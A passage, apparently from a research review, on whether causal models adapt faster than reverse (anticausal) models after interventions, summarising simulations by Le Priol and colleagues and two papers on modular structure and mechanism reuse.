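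The advantage can reverse if someone intervenes on the effect, for example by handing out umbrellas at random. The effect then no longer depends on the cause, so the causal model has to change its whole table. In one set of simulations with 20 categories, the reverse model adapted faster after such interventions. The causal model still adapted faster when Le Priol and colleagues averaged over both kinds of intervention, because its lead after changes to the cause was larger. With sparser tables, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect.

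*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compared models made of separate modules and found that those with the right causal structure adapted slightly faster after an intervention. Their updates were mostly confined to the modules that the intervention had changed. The experiments gave the models their causal structure in advance, so they don't show that gradient descent would find it.

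Even with the right structure, a learner adapts quickly only if it has already learned the mechanisms involved. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), a learner that could reuse mechanisms from earlier systems did about as well as one that was given the correct ones to reuse, even with few examples of the new system. But when the new system's last step was multiplication modulo a fixed number, which no earlier system contained, the first learner did no better than one trained only on the new system's data.
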